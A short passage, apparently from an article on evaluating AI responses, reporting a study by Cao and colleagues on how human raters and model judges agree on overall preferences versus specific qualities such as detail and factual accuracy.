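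Asking narrower questions can also help. Cao and colleagues had seven people compare responses in 21 cases that had divided model judges. Pairs of people agreed on which response was better 57.6 percent of the time, but they agreed on specific qualities, such as which response had more detail, 92.8 percent of the time. They apparently saw the same differences but weighted them differently. A project could collect the specific judgments and state how much each quality should count.

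This works less well for questions of fact. When two model judges preferred different responses, they agreed on which was more factually accurate only 64.2 percent of the time, compared with 85.9 percent for all qualities. Disputes about accuracy still need an expert or an answer that someone can check.
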